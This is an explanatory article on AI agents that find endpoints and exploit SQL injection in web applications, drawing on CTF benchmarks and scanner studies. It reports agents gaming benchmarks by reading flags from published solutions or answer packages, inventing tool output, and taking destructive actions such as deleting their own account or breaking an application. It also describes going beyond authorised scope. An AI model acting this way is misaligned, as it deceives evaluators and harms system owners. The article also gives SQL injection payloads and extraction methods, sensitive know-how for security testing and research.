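# Automated web exploitation by AI agents: finding endpoints, testing parameters and SQL injection

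## Web applications, SQL injection and the tools used to test them

Automated web exploitation by AI agents is the use of language models to find and exploit security flaws in web applications without a person directing each step. A language model alone only produces text. Researchers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Most of this work belongs to penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before criminals do. The literature is young, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found two papers from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

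SQL injection is a flaw that lets outsiders alter the instructions an application sends to its database. Both the flaw and the programs that look for it are much older than these agents. An agent sends the same kinds of request as a human tester and often uses the same programs.

### One request, from browser to database

Imagine a small online bookshop. A customer who has already logged in types "Woolf" into the author search box, and the browser sends the shop's server a few lines of text. The important ones look roughly like this:

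```
GET /books?author=Woolf&sort=price
Cookie: session=7f3a09
```

The request method here is GET, which browsers use to fetch a page. POST, the other common method, usually carries the contents of a form. The method and the address `/books` together make an endpoint, a place where the application accepts requests. GET `/books` lists books, while POST `/books` might let staff add one and would be a separate endpoint with its own code and bugs. The values after the question mark, `author` and `sort`, are parameters, which the application reads and acts on.

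The cookie line is needed because HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to communicate, does not link one request to the next. At login, the shop gave the browser a random string, which the browser sends with every later request so that the server can tell whose request it is. The series of requests linked this way is called a session. Sessions expire, and a tester may then be looking at the login page instead of the page under test.

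On the server, the code behind the endpoint takes the value "Woolf", puts it into a query in SQL (the language used to give instructions to most business databases) and passes the query to the database. The database returns the matching rows, and the code arranges them as a page. The server sends the page back with a three-digit status code, which customers rarely see but testers watch closely. A 200 means success, a 302 redirects the browser to another address (often the login page), a 403 means the server refused the request, a 404 means nothing exists at the requested address, and a 500 means something on the server failed.

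The search box is only the most obvious input. In *Practical Identification of SQL Injection Vulnerabilities*, a guide for administrators, Dougherty (2012) pointed out that any data that travels from the user to the database is a possible route for an attack. That includes cookies and the headers that identify the browser and the page the user came from. Limits that the page imposes don't help much. If the shop's search box accepts only letters, that check runs in the customer's browser, so a tester can remove or bypass it, as TrustedSec's *Intro to Web App Security Testing* explains.

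### How input becomes part of a query

Suppose the shop's programmer built the query by gluing pieces of text together: a fixed beginning, then whatever the customer typed, then a closing quotation mark. For the search above, the database receives:

```
SELECT title, price FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the author's name starts and stops. A customer can find the flaw by accident by searching for "O'Brien". The apostrophe is the same character as the closing quotation mark, so the database ends the name after the O and parses "Brien" as SQL. It isn't valid SQL there, so the query fails.

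An attacker uses the same accident deliberately. With suitable input, the query becomes:

```
SELECT title, price FROM books WHERE author = '' OR '1' = '1'
```

The programmer's query asks for books by one author. The injected query asks for books where the author is blank or where 1 equals 1, and since 1 always equals 1, it returns the whole table. That is harmless in a catalogue, but on a page of past orders the same trick could expose other customers' orders. *SQL Injection*, a page from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a query meant to return only the current user's items. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so adding an always-true OR condition at the end cancels the ownership check along with the other conditions, and the user sees every item in the table.

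OWASP traces the problem to the fact that SQL draws no real line between instructions and data. The remedy is to draw that line in the application:

```
SELECT title, price FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

In this parameterised form, the programmer fixes the whole instruction in advance and supplies the author's name separately. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the database then looks for an author whose name is exactly what the customer typed, including any apostrophes. But a question mark can't stand in for a column name, so the shop's `sort` parameter needs a different defence.

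MySQL, a widely used database, has supported parameterised queries, a defence against SQL injection, since 2004, but the flaw persists. The US agencies CISA and the FBI cited that date in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert they issued after attackers used SQL injection in a file transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. What an attacker gains depends on the database and on the privileges of the account the application uses to connect. Attackers can usually read data and can often change or delete it. In some configurations they can also read files on the server or run operating system commands.

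### What the tester can observe

Testers classify SQL injection by how the database's answer reaches them. In 2005, NCC Group's *Data-mining with SQL Injection and Inference* distinguished attacks that return data in the page, attacks that send it through another channel such as email, and attacks that return no data and work by inference. The paper described inference as relatively unknown, but it is now routine, and it matters for automation because it takes so many requests.

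SQL injection is easier to exploit when the page displays the query's results, as the bookshop's search page does. SQL's UNION operator combines the results of two queries, so an attacker who can extend the shop's query can add a second one that makes customer records appear among the novels. Both queries must return the same number of columns with compatible types, so a tester first has to work out the number and types, usually by trial and error.

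Error messages help with this. If the shop's code passes database errors through to the page, the O'Brien search produces a message that identifies the database product and sometimes the line of code at fault. Y-Security's *Testing for SQL Injection* (2026), a copy of the relevant chapter of OWASP's testing guide, recommends checking the page's source as well, since an error sometimes reaches the browser without appearing on the screen. Many applications return only a 500 error or a generic apology, and testing without the database's error messages is called blind SQL injection. In the guide's view, most SQL injection in real applications is of this kind, though it gives no count.

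In blind SQL injection, the tester can add a condition to the query that is always true, then one that is always false, and compare the resulting pages. If the first page shows Woolf's novels and the second an empty list, the database has evaluated the condition, and the parameter is injectable. The tester can then substitute a condition that reveals data, such as whether the first character of a stored password comes before "m".

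Halving the range of possible characters with each question makes this fast enough to be practical. The open-source program sqlmap automates the procedure and, according to its documentation, needs no more than seven requests per character of ordinary text. Seven are enough because the basic character set has 128 members, and 2⁷ = 128. A 32-character value therefore takes at most 7 × 32 = 224 requests.

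If the true and false pages are identical, the tester can use a condition that makes the database pause for a few seconds when the answer is yes. The same halving works, but more slowly. With a five-second pause and yes answers half the time, the 224 requests involve about 560 seconds of waiting, a little over nine minutes for one value. Network delays can also be mistaken for these pauses. If the application uses the parameter in several queries, the pauses add up unexpectedly, which Y-Security gives as a known cause of muddled output from sqlmap.

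The testing guide and sqlmap's developers each list five SQL injection techniques. Both lists include UNION queries, errors, yes/no differences and delays. The guide's fifth technique is the separate channel, while the developers' is stacked queries, in which the attacker ends the original instruction and appends a complete new one. Whether stacked queries work depends on the database and the programming interface used to access it.

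### sqlmap, Burp Suite and the older scanners

sqlmap needs a request to work on. It varies the parameters in that request, works through its techniques in a set order and reports which ones succeed. According to sqlmap's *Features*, it covers GET and POST parameters, cookies and the two browser headers mentioned above, and it can renew a session that expires partway through a run. Finding the flaw is only the start of what it does. It can go on to identify the database product, list the tables and copy their contents, and on some databases it can read files or run commands on the server.

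Dougherty's guide contains logs from three demonstrations of sqlmap against deliberately vulnerable software, which show how fast it is and what it needs from its operator. In the first, sqlmap found in 30 requests that one parameter was open to three techniques. The log covers seventeen seconds, ten of which were spent on the delay test. In another, the flaw was behind a login. sqlmap found it in 106 requests, although a preliminary check had suggested that the parameter might not be injectable. Dougherty notes that sqlmap would have missed the flaw if the operator had not supplied the session cookie. In the remaining demonstration, sqlmap met a redirect partway through, displayed a prompt about whether to follow it, and waited for an answer.

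Burp Suite, made by PortSwigger, has a broader set of tools than sqlmap and leaves more to the tester. King's *Burp Suite Cheatsheet* describes its central tool, an intercepting proxy that sits between browser and server, records the traffic and lets the tester change a request before it reaches the server. PentesterLab's *Security Glossary* lists the tools around the proxy. Repeater resends a single request with changes the tester makes by hand, while Intruder automates this and sends many variations. Comparer shows the differences between two responses, which is what a yes/no test requires. Scanner, available only in the paid edition, looks for vulnerabilities automatically. Burp and sqlmap work well together because sqlmap can read its targets from Burp's log. A human tester might browse the bookshop through Burp for an hour, notice that `author` behaves oddly, and give that one request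 to sqlmap.

Conventional scanners had automated much of this long before language models. A crawler follows links to list pages and their inputs. The scanner then sends each input a set of probes and applies rules to detect signs of a vulnerability, such as a known database error, a difference between the pages returned for true and false conditions, or a response that arrives five seconds late. Dougherty advised administrators to explore an application by hand first and then let the crawler find the links they had missed. On targets that suit the rules, the process can run without a person. Hunt, in *Everything you wanted to know about SQL*, warned that automated tools can search the web for vulnerable sites.

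Free software could find SQL injection in a simple search box in 2012, so an agent that does the same adds no new capability. The interesting results are on targets where a scanner fails, or where it succeeds only because a skilled person has logged in, picked the right request and answered the scanner's prompts.

### The agent loop

An agent for web testing has four parts. The first is the model, which reads and produces text. The second is a set of tools that turn some of that text into action. These may include a program that sends web requests, a browser, or a command line from which the model can run sqlmap or anything else on the machine. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tabulated eight representative research systems, seven of which gave the model a command line. The third part is the history, a running record of actions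 and results that the model receives at each turn. Without it, the model would have no record of its previous request. The fourth is a stopping rule, which ends the run when the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or reports that it has finished.

On the bookshop site, the loop might begin with the model requesting the front page. The tool returns the page, and the model finds the search form and requests a search for "Woolf", then one for "O'Brien". The second search returns a 500 error. This suggests that the `author` parameter may be vulnerable, so the model can run sqlmap on it, read the report and decide whether more testing is needed.

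The earliest systems needed a human operator. The first version of PentestGPT could suggest what to try next, but the operator had to run each command and paste the output back, as He and colleagues recount. Later agents ran the commands themselves, so their ability to use the tools mattered more. Deng and colleagues studied 200 failed runs and found that in 26 per cent the agent lacked a tool or got its syntax wrong. When they gave PentestGPT the missing documentation, its success rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27 to 38 per cent. Agents' failure to abandon unproductive lines of attack is harder to fix. The same researchers found that agents have no good way to judge how many steps a line of attack will need, so they commit to unproductive ones too early and spend too much effort on them.

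A scanner such as sqlmap also works in a loop, sending a request, reading the response and using it to choose the next request. But programmers wrote sqlmap's choices in advance, so it can react only to situations they foresaw. Suppose the bookshop's order page rejects every probe with the message "References look like BK-1234". A scanner without a rule for that message gets the same rejection for each probe and moves on. A language model can read the message and put its next test inside a correctly formatted reference.

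That flexibility makes an agent's tests harder to repeat. A scanner with fixed settings sends much the same requests to a page on every run, and its owner can say exactly what it checked. An agent may take a different route each time. Deng and colleagues reported the best of three attempts for this reason, which is a reasonable research convention but produces more flattering figures than a single attempt would. An agent's clean report on the bookshop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent may never have tried the vulnerable parameter. In practice the two approaches mix, since an agent with a command line can run a scanner for the systematic part of the work.

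### Permission and scope

A web request doesn't show whether its sender had permission. Searching for "O'Brien" and then a hundred odd variations is a security test if the bookshop's owner agreed to it, and usually a criminal offence if not. When sqlmap starts, it prints a notice that using it against a target without prior mutual consent is illegal and that the user is responsible. Companies with bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give standing permission to test, but only within the limits they publish.

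Dougherty wanted testers to have explicit permission from whoever administers the system and, even then, to work on a copy rather than the live application, because testing can cause damage. The always-true condition from the bookshop example does no harm in a search, but an application may use the same value in several queries. If one of those queries deletes or updates records, the condition applies the change to every row in the table. Y-Security gives this warning twice, and PortSwigger's *Burp Suite documentation* advises users to back up target systems before they begin.

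Permission also has a scope, which specifies the hosts, accounts, hours and kinds of test it covers. In a conventional tool, the scope is a setting. sqlmap, for instance, can take addresses from a log and ignore any that don't match a pattern. An agent's scope may exist only in its written instructions, which cannot block a connection. If the agent has a command line, it can reach any address its machine can reach, unless someone has restricted the network around it. The bookshop might well send customers to another company's site to pay. An agent that follows that redirect and keeps testing has gone beyond what its client could authorise, because the bookshop's owner cannot consent for the payment company.

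## How a web application's responses guide an agent

An agent testing the bookshop from outside, within the scope the shop's owner has set, cannot see the code or the database. It can learn how they work only from the responses to its own requests, and each new request depends on how the model interprets the last response.

Researchers mostly study this loop in capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attack should reach it, and a player solves the challenge by submitting it. In a CTF version of the bookshop, the flag might be stored in a database table that no page displays.

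### Why web challenges suit agents

Web requests and most responses are a few lines of text, so a language model can write and read them without much help. Responses usually arrive within about a second, so the agent spends little of its run waiting for the target.

Binary exploitation, the CTF category in which players attack compiled programs, was harder for early models than web exploitation. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that those models struggled to understand compiled code. Attacks on it also tended to need a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program, which the models could not operate. Web challenges had other obstacles, such as unusual application logic and attacks with several linked steps. Agents that can run tools are now less hindered by the obstacles in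 both categories.

A failed web request also does little harm. If the bookshop rejects a search, the server is still running and the agent can try another. Some login pages lock an account after five wrong passwords, but a single bad action can more easily end the attempt in other categories. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) logged 3,024 attempts on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of past competition problems, and 158 succeeded. The most common cause of failure was reaching a spending limit of about $3, which ended 1,296 attempts. Another 870 stalled, typically because the agent had opened a program that waited for keyboard input or had started a script that never finished. In binary exploitation, scripts often waited indefinitely for output that the target never produced, whereas a web tool can give up on a request after a fixed time.

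Finally, a checker can confirm that the agent has the right flag by comparing two strings, but this doesn't show how the agent got it. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the logs behind 1,056 flags that agents recovered from four CTF benchmarks. An executed attack supported 72.9 per cent of the flags. For another 10.9 per cent, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 16.2 per cent had neither kind of support, mostly because the flag was somewhere the agent could simply read it. In one web challenge, the agent could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. A language model assigned most of these labels, and security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with it on 93.5 per cent of the genuine solves.

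### What each signal reveals

The status code is the easiest signal to read and among the least specific. A 500 after the search for "O'Brien" could come from a SQL injection flaw or from a harmless bug in the code that formats names for display. A 403 suggests that a page exists but is off limits, though some applications return it for every address in a section of the site, including those with no page. A 200 doesn't show that the page is the one the agent was looking for.

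An error message can save an agent dozens of requests. If it includes the name of the database product and the broken query, the agent can see which database it is dealing with and where its input ended up. But an error message reflects only the point where the code stopped. When the bookshop's order page rejects the format of a reference, the input has failed a check that comes before the query, so the agent still knows nothing about the query itself. The absence of a database error is ambiguous too, because the query may be properly parameterised, or it may be vulnerable in an application that hides its errors.

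The yes/no test relies on changes in a page's content, but pages also change for unrelated reasons. The bookshop might show a random recommendation or a stock count, so an agent should send an identical request twice and note any differences between the responses. An unchanged page doesn't rule out a flaw, because the application may use the value in a query whose result it never displays, such as one that records searches.

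A delay can come from the injected pause, a busy server or a slow search, and context helps to identify the cause. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which followed players working with an AI assistant, describes a high-scoring team that told the assistant a server's delay appeared to be intentional. A lower-scoring team pasted in its output with much less explanation.

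### How much one answer is worth

Suppose the secret is a string of 12 characters, each drawn from 64 equally likely symbols, and the agent can get only yes/no answers from the bookshop. Each answer carries at most one bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. One character takes six bits, because 2⁶ = 64, so the whole string takes 12 × 6 = 72 bits. No strategy can guarantee finding the string in fewer than 72 answers, and halving the remaining candidates with each answer takes exactly 72. If an error message contained the string, the agent would get all 72 bits in a single response.

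This assumes the answers are correct. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the probability that all 72 are right is 0.99⁷², or about 48 per cent, so the agent will get the wrong string more often than not.

An agent can reduce these errors by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 72 majority answers are right is then about 98 per cent, but the number of requests triples to 216.

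The agent needs fewer requests if it checks each character. After six answers have narrowed a character down to one symbol, the agent can use a seventh question to check that symbol, and start the character again if the answer is no. With the same error rate, this takes about 90 requests on average and gives the right string about 99 per cent of the time.

Both remedies assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. This is often untrue of web applications.

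### Where feedback misleads

Caching can mislead the agent. Many sites store a copy of a recent page and return it when the same request arrives again. If the agent sends a request three times and takes the majority result, two of the responses may be copies of the first, so the repeats add no evidence. Worse, a badly configured cache may ignore the parameter under test when matching requests. The true and false conditions then return the same stored page, and a vulnerable parameter looks safe.

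Network delay causes errors in clusters. If the server is overloaded for a minute, every timing question in that minute may seem to be answered yes. Spreading the repeats out helps, as does mixing in ordinary requests that should return at once. If those are slow too, the delay is not evidence about the database.

A generic error page hides the cause of an error. The bookshop might show the same page for a database failure, a badly formatted order number and an outage at its payment company. An agent that sees this page after every unusual input knows that something failed, but it can't tell whether the input reached a query.

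Some applications return a "page not found" message with a status code of 200. An agent that relies on the code alone will conclude that every address it guesses exists. It can avoid this mistake by first requesting an address that almost certainly doesn't exist, then comparing later responses with that one.

Blocking pages are harder to interpret. Many sites use a web application firewall, which rejects suspicious requests before they reach the application. If the firewall blocks both the true and the false condition, the responses match, and the agent may record the parameter as safe even though neither test reached the application. If it blocks only one, the responses differ, and the agent may report a flaw that doesn't exist.

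The model can also invent feedback. He et al. describe a failure in which the model writes lines that look like a tool's output without having called the tool. The developers of EnIGMA, a CTF agent, named this "soliloquizing". The model then bases its next decision on a response that no server sent, and pass/fail scores can't detect the error.

### Feedback on a step and on the whole task

The flag shows that the whole task is complete, but the agent gets it only at the end. Until then, the agent has to judge its progress from the application's responses, each of which gives feedback on one step, such as whether a condition reached the database. Guessing the flag provides almost no feedback, because if it is the 12-character string from the calculation above, a wrong guess eliminates only one of 2⁷² (about 4.7 × 10²¹) candidates.

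That judgement can go wrong even when every response is accurate. In the competition study, an agent had to find a password in a program with a graphical interface, but its machine had no display and the program wouldn't start. The agent spent the rest of its budget trying to fix the display problem. The error messages were correct, but they concerned a step the agent didn't need. In a later run, the agent solved the challenge after a person steered it towards analysing the code without running the program, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to inspect the code more widely.

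An agent can succeed at individual steps and still fail the whole task. According to He and colleagues, the average score in PentestEval, a benchmark that splits a penetration test into 346 smaller tasks, was 0.41, while fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6 per cent of the tests. A pass/fail score doesn't distinguish an agent that missed only the last step from one that never got started. Researchers can measure partial progress with checkpoints, as *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) does for ten agents on ten challenges.

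Flaws in business logic often give neither kind of feedback. For example, the bookshop's gift vouchers might be meant to work once, but a customer with two open baskets can spend the same voucher in both. The server returns a 200 and an ordinary receipt each time, without an error or a delay. To recognise the flaw, the agent has to know how the business intends vouchers to work. A real shop also has no flag to confirm the discovery. Macaulay and colleagues list new flaws of this kind among the web problems that agents still struggled with in mid-2026, along with race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of nearly simultaneous requests. They attribute the difficulty to the lack of published solutions to similar problems, and expect it to lessen once someone publishes one.

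### Are web tasks easier for agents?

If readable feedback were decisive, agents would score higher on web challenges than in other categories. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

The best evidence in favour comes from *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), which introduced CTFTiny, a benchmark of 50 challenges. Claude 4 Sonnet solved all of the web challenges, 81 per cent of those in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and 75 per cent of those in cryptography. But the last two categories make up 28 of the 50, so the perfect web score is based on a small number of challenges.

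On the 180 NYU CTF Bench problems that Lee and colleagues used, agents solved web and reverse engineering problems at almost the same rate, and solved both more often than cryptography and binary exploitation problems. The published percentages imply that only 15 were web problems. If every agent had solved one more of them, the web average would have risen by nearly seven percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

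The competition study suggests the opposite. It ran four agents, each with three models, on 17 challenges. Across all twelve combinations, the agents solved cryptography challenges more than twice as often as web challenges.

| Source | Web | Cryptography | Reverse engineering | Binary exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 75% | 81% | – |
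| Lee and colleagues, average of six model and agent pairs | 18% | 10% | 18% | 11% |
| *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, total for twelve combinations | 21% | 50% | 17% | – |

The competition had only two web challenges, and agents' results varied widely around the average. A commercial agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved both. The two agents built specifically for CTFs solved neither with any model, largely because their tools could not maintain an interactive web session, so their score reflects the limits of those tools as much as the difficulty of the category. The choice of model mattered even more. The average success rate across the four agents was 49 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and 15 per cent with the older Haiku 3.5.

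Other evidence also counts against the claim. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports on an agent that entered picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University, and finished in the top 23.6 per cent of teams. It did better than human players of similar skill at cryptography and reverse engineering, and worse at web challenges. The paper's explanation is that the first two categories mostly require a player to understand source code. Cryptography challenges also tend to let an agent write, run and correct a program on its own machine, without going through a server. In the logs that Milner and colleagues studied, exploitation in most categories, but not web, consisted of writing and running such a program.

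Category averages also depend on how hard the chosen problems are. *KryptoPilot* (2026) states that cryptography has consistently had the lowest solve rates in CTFs, while Macaulay and colleagues say language models solved it before other categories. Both can be right, because agents quickly learned the well-known attacks, while problems based on recent mathematical research remained difficult.

The length of a task may matter more than its category. Deng and colleagues found that the 104 web challenges in their tests typically needed one to three steps, and that better tools would resolve 68 per cent of the failures. On a simulated company network where attacks took five to ten steps, 79 per cent of failures persisted with better tools, so results on short web challenges are a poor predictor of results on long web tests.

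The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the order of the categories has probably shifted since. In the qualifying round of DiceCTF 2026, a leading competition, language models solved almost all the binary exploitation challenges, according to Macaulay and colleagues. They also consider agents increasingly capable of classic SQL injection, but they base this on observing competitions and give no solve rates. The evidence supports the narrower claim that agents do well on short web tasks with a familiar kind of flaw, provided their tools can maintain a session.

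### Checkable success as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. CTFs suit this method because the scoring rule can just compare two strings. *Minerva* (2026), which applies the method to analysing cyber threat reports, describes the basic procedure. The model produces a group of answers to one prompt, a program scores each answer, and training favours those that score above the rest of the group. Nobody has to grade the answers by hand or train a second model as a judge.

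The procedure works badly when success is rare. Suppose an agent solves a challenge once in a hundred attempts and makes eight attempts per group. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. When that happens, every attempt scores zero, so there is no better attempt for training to reinforce. A paper by He and colleagues identifies the rarity of successful attacks as the main remaining obstacle for agents trained this way. Resetting the target before each attempt also adds work.

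The check also has to be reliable. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a language model to reproduce known bugs in open-source programs. The check had to be accurate, use little compute and give the same verdict every time. A language model could not serve as the check because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

Researchers can also use flags to select training examples. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents 658 challenges packaged to run automatically. Training on 486 successful runs improved results on three benchmarks by up to 9.9 percentage points. Milner and colleagues object that a run only has to obtain the flag to be used for training, so nobody examines how the agent obtained it.

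The concern is realistic even when the grader works as intended. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent access to web search, the agent installed a public software package that contained the benchmark's answers and read the flag from it. That run would have earned the full reward if the reward were based only on the flag.

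## Finding endpoints and inputs

An agent can only test the inputs it knows about. On the bookshop site, the vulnerable `author` parameter was in a search form on the front page, but many inputs are harder to find. Some appear only after login or halfway through a purchase, and others belong to old pages that nothing links to any more. Endpoint enumeration means listing the endpoints and parameters that an application exposes.

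### Listing the bookshop's endpoints

The agent first requests the front page and notes every link and form. It then requests the linked pages and repeats the process until it finds no new links. Forms are especially useful because they show parameter names, such as `author` and `sort` in the search form.

Some addresses appear only in page scripts, the programs a site sends to the browser. When a customer clicks "Add to basket", a script sends a request in the background, and the agent can find the request's address and parameters by reading the script. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) includes this step in reconnaissance, the information-gathering stage of a penetration test, and lists it among the tasks a language model can help with.

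A site may also publish an interface description, which is a file listing endpoints and parameters for outside developers. If the bookshop lets publishers check stock levels, the file might list GET `/stock`, which no customer page uses. These descriptions save a lot of work, but *APISENSOR* (2026) warns that they are often incomplete or inconsistent because applications change quickly.

The agent can then run a program that requests each address on a long list of common ones and compares the response with the one for an address that doesn't exist. On the bookshop site, this finds `/old-search`, which the staff forgot to remove after a redesign. Wang, Zhang and colleagues caution in *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) that guessing on this scale can disrupt normal service.

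Finally, the agent repeats the process with each account the owner has supplied. While it stays logged in, it can find past orders through a customer account and the form for adding books through a staff account. Comparing the two lists of endpoints also shows which ones customers should not be able to use, and a test for access-control flaws would start with those.

The resulting inventory might look like this:

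| Endpoint | Parameters | How the agent found it | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET `/books` | `author`, `sort` | Search form | None |
| POST `/basket` | `book`, `quantity`, `voucher` | Page script | Customer |
| GET `/stock` | `isbn` | Interface description | Publisher |
| GET `/old-search` | `author` | Guessed name | None |
| GET `/orders/{reference}` | `reference` | Link on the account page | Customer |
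| POST `/books` | `title`, `price` | Form for adding books | Staff |

The agent needs an inventory of endpoints as well as a log of addresses. On the order page, for example, a customer with 200 orders has 200 order addresses, but the same code handles all of them, so the agent should record one endpoint with the reference as a parameter. *APISENSOR* describes software that rebuilds such an inventory from recorded traffic. The software achieved an F1 score of about 95 per cent on more than 10,000 requests to six applications, where F1 penalises both wrong and missed entries. However, it can only organise requests that somebody has already made.

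The agent also has to decide when to stop looking. Of the 200 failed runs that Deng and colleagues studied, 16 per cent failed because the agent committed to one attack without enough reconnaissance, and another 12 per cent failed because it kept gathering information and never acted on it.

### What crawlers do well and where they stop

A crawler is good at covering large sites. It keeps a queue of unvisited addresses, works through thousands of them inexpensively, and records where it went. For the bookshop's catalogue, help pages and simple forms, a language model would add expense but little benefit.

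Conventional crawlers often fail when actions have to happen in a particular order, such as putting a book in the basket before paying. *YURASCANNER* (Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues, 2025) describes a real application in which reaching and submitting a vulnerable form for creating coupons took six steps. A crawler that picks its next action from a queue or at random seldom gets such a sequence right, and it may click "Log out" on the way. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a scanner that follows every link logs itself out as soon as it starts exploring.

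A crawler can also miss a control that any user would notice. In Piwigo, a photo gallery program, one control is a text label styled as a button, and the code that responds to a click is elsewhere on the page. A crawler that searches for standard buttons or elements with their own click code misses it.

In *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) solved this problem without a language model. Their scanner, also called SpiderSapien, checks whether the mouse pointer would change shape over an element, as it does over a link, and whether anything is covering the element. If a form has opened in a pop-up window, the scanner fills it in before trying anything behind the window, because a click outside might close the form. On average, these rules increased the amount of server code the scanner reached by 32 per cent.

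### What a model adds

Rules work less well on forms. A box labelled "number of hours" needs a number, but the page's code may not mark it as numeric in a way a crawler can recognise. Other requirements depend on what is already in the database, such as the requirement that a new username be unique. A language model can read the label or the error message and choose a plausible value.

SpiderSapien uses a model mainly to fill in forms and leaves most of the exploring to fixed rules. Olsson and colleagues found that the model increased average code coverage by 42 per cent compared with the same scanner using older form-filling rules. The benefit varied widely between applications. In Kanboard, where a user must complete a form to create a project, coverage rose from 7,286 lines to 16,668, but in Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform, it rose by only about 3 per cent. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash,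 is relatively cheap, and its calls cost about $21 in total for eight-hour scans of nine applications.

A model can also infer what an application is for. YuraScanner, built by Stafeev and colleagues, starts with a short crawl and gives the text of menus, links and buttons to a model. The model lists tasks based on this text, such as adding a product, and carries out each one in a browser, choosing one action at a time. On the bookshop site, the words "basket", "voucher" and "delivery" would suggest a purchase with several stages before the agent had seen the payment page.

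These inferences need checking. Stafeev and colleagues reviewed 2,361 tasks that the model proposed for ten applications, and 23 per cent referred to functions that didn't exist. For example, the model proposed looking up membership plans in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. YuraScanner finished 37 per cent of the valid tasks and reached the second-to-last step in another 25 per cent. Tasks most often failed because a precondition wasn't met, such as having a product in the catalogue to edit.

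Crawlers and models both miss endpoints that no page, script or description mentions, unless the name is easy to guess. They also miss most of what is visible only to accounts they don't have. Both have difficulty reaching functions that appear only after earlier actions. YuraScanner, for example, makes its task list once, near the start. In HotCRP, which manages submissions to academic conferences, it never completed a paper submission, so it missed the pages for reviewing papers.

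More capable exploration also does more damage. YuraScanner generated a task to delete a user, deleted the only account it had, and could not log back in. SpiderSapien found Piwigo's update function, ran it and broke the application. Olsson and colleagues had a model screen forms for dangerous changes, such as a new password for the current user, but this did not prevent the Piwigo update. Both tools were working on disposable copies of the applications.

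### How much of an application they reach

Few studies measure agents' endpoint coverage against that of conventional crawlers. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve scanners that use a model to explore, which are narrower than general penetration-testing agents. Coverage is hard to measure partly because researchers rarely have a complete list of an application's endpoints. He et al. suggest that web testing has attracted fewer specialised agents than some other areas because its attack surface is open-ended and hard to formalise. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng et al., 2025) avoids the problem by using fixed tools to collect the information and testing models only on the steps that follow.

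The closest thing to an endpoint count comes from Stafeev and colleagues, who ran YuraScanner and three conventional crawlers, all with working logins, on ten applications for up to four hours each. YuraScanner found 971 forms and 7,175 addresses. Black Widow, the strongest published scanner in the comparison, found 1,130 forms and 9,725 addresses. The two tools had only 339 forms in common, so adding YuraScanner's results to Black Widow's increased the number of forms by 56 per cent. About 14 per cent of the forms YuraScanner found were more than three steps into a task, and none of the conventional crawlers found any of those.

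Olsson and colleagues compared seven scanners, including their own, SpiderSapien, on nine applications. Each scan lasted eight hours, and they measured coverage by the number of lines of code that ran on the server. SpiderSapien, which uses a language model for selected jobs, reached an average of 48 per cent more code than Black Ostrich, which uses no language model, and 84 per cent more than YuraScanner, which lets a model direct the exploration. The exact margins are uncertain because the team was testing its own scanner and mostly ran one scan per application. When they repeated the Piwigo scan, a broken update cut its coverage from 50,996 lines to 28,121.

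A scanner can raise its count of executed lines of code by sending requests that fail, because the count includes error-handling code. It can raise its page count by visiting many versions of the same page. Wang and colleagues compared their model-guided scanner, Hoyen, with Black Widow and Burp Suite on 12 applications. On Drupal, a content management system, Black Widow reached 198 pages and Hoyen reached 93, largely because Black Widow scanned nearly identical pages in several languages. On PrestaShop, an online shop, Burp Suite reached eight pages and Hoyen reached one. Burp Suite had tried likely directory names, a simple technique that Hoyen didn't use. Hoyen ran on Gemini 1.0, an early model, but a newer model would miss the same directories unless something prompted it to guess them.

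TinyFileManager is small enough that Olsson and colleagues could list by hand all 39 of its relevant states, such as uploading a file or changing its permissions. All seven scanners together reached only 16 of them, even with automatic logins, which the researchers had added because many of the scanners could not sign in to some of the applications by themselves.

### Naming a known vulnerability

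There is better evidence on the related question of whether general penetration-testing agents can identify the vulnerability in their target. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored identification and exploitation separately, whereas a single pass/fail result combines them.

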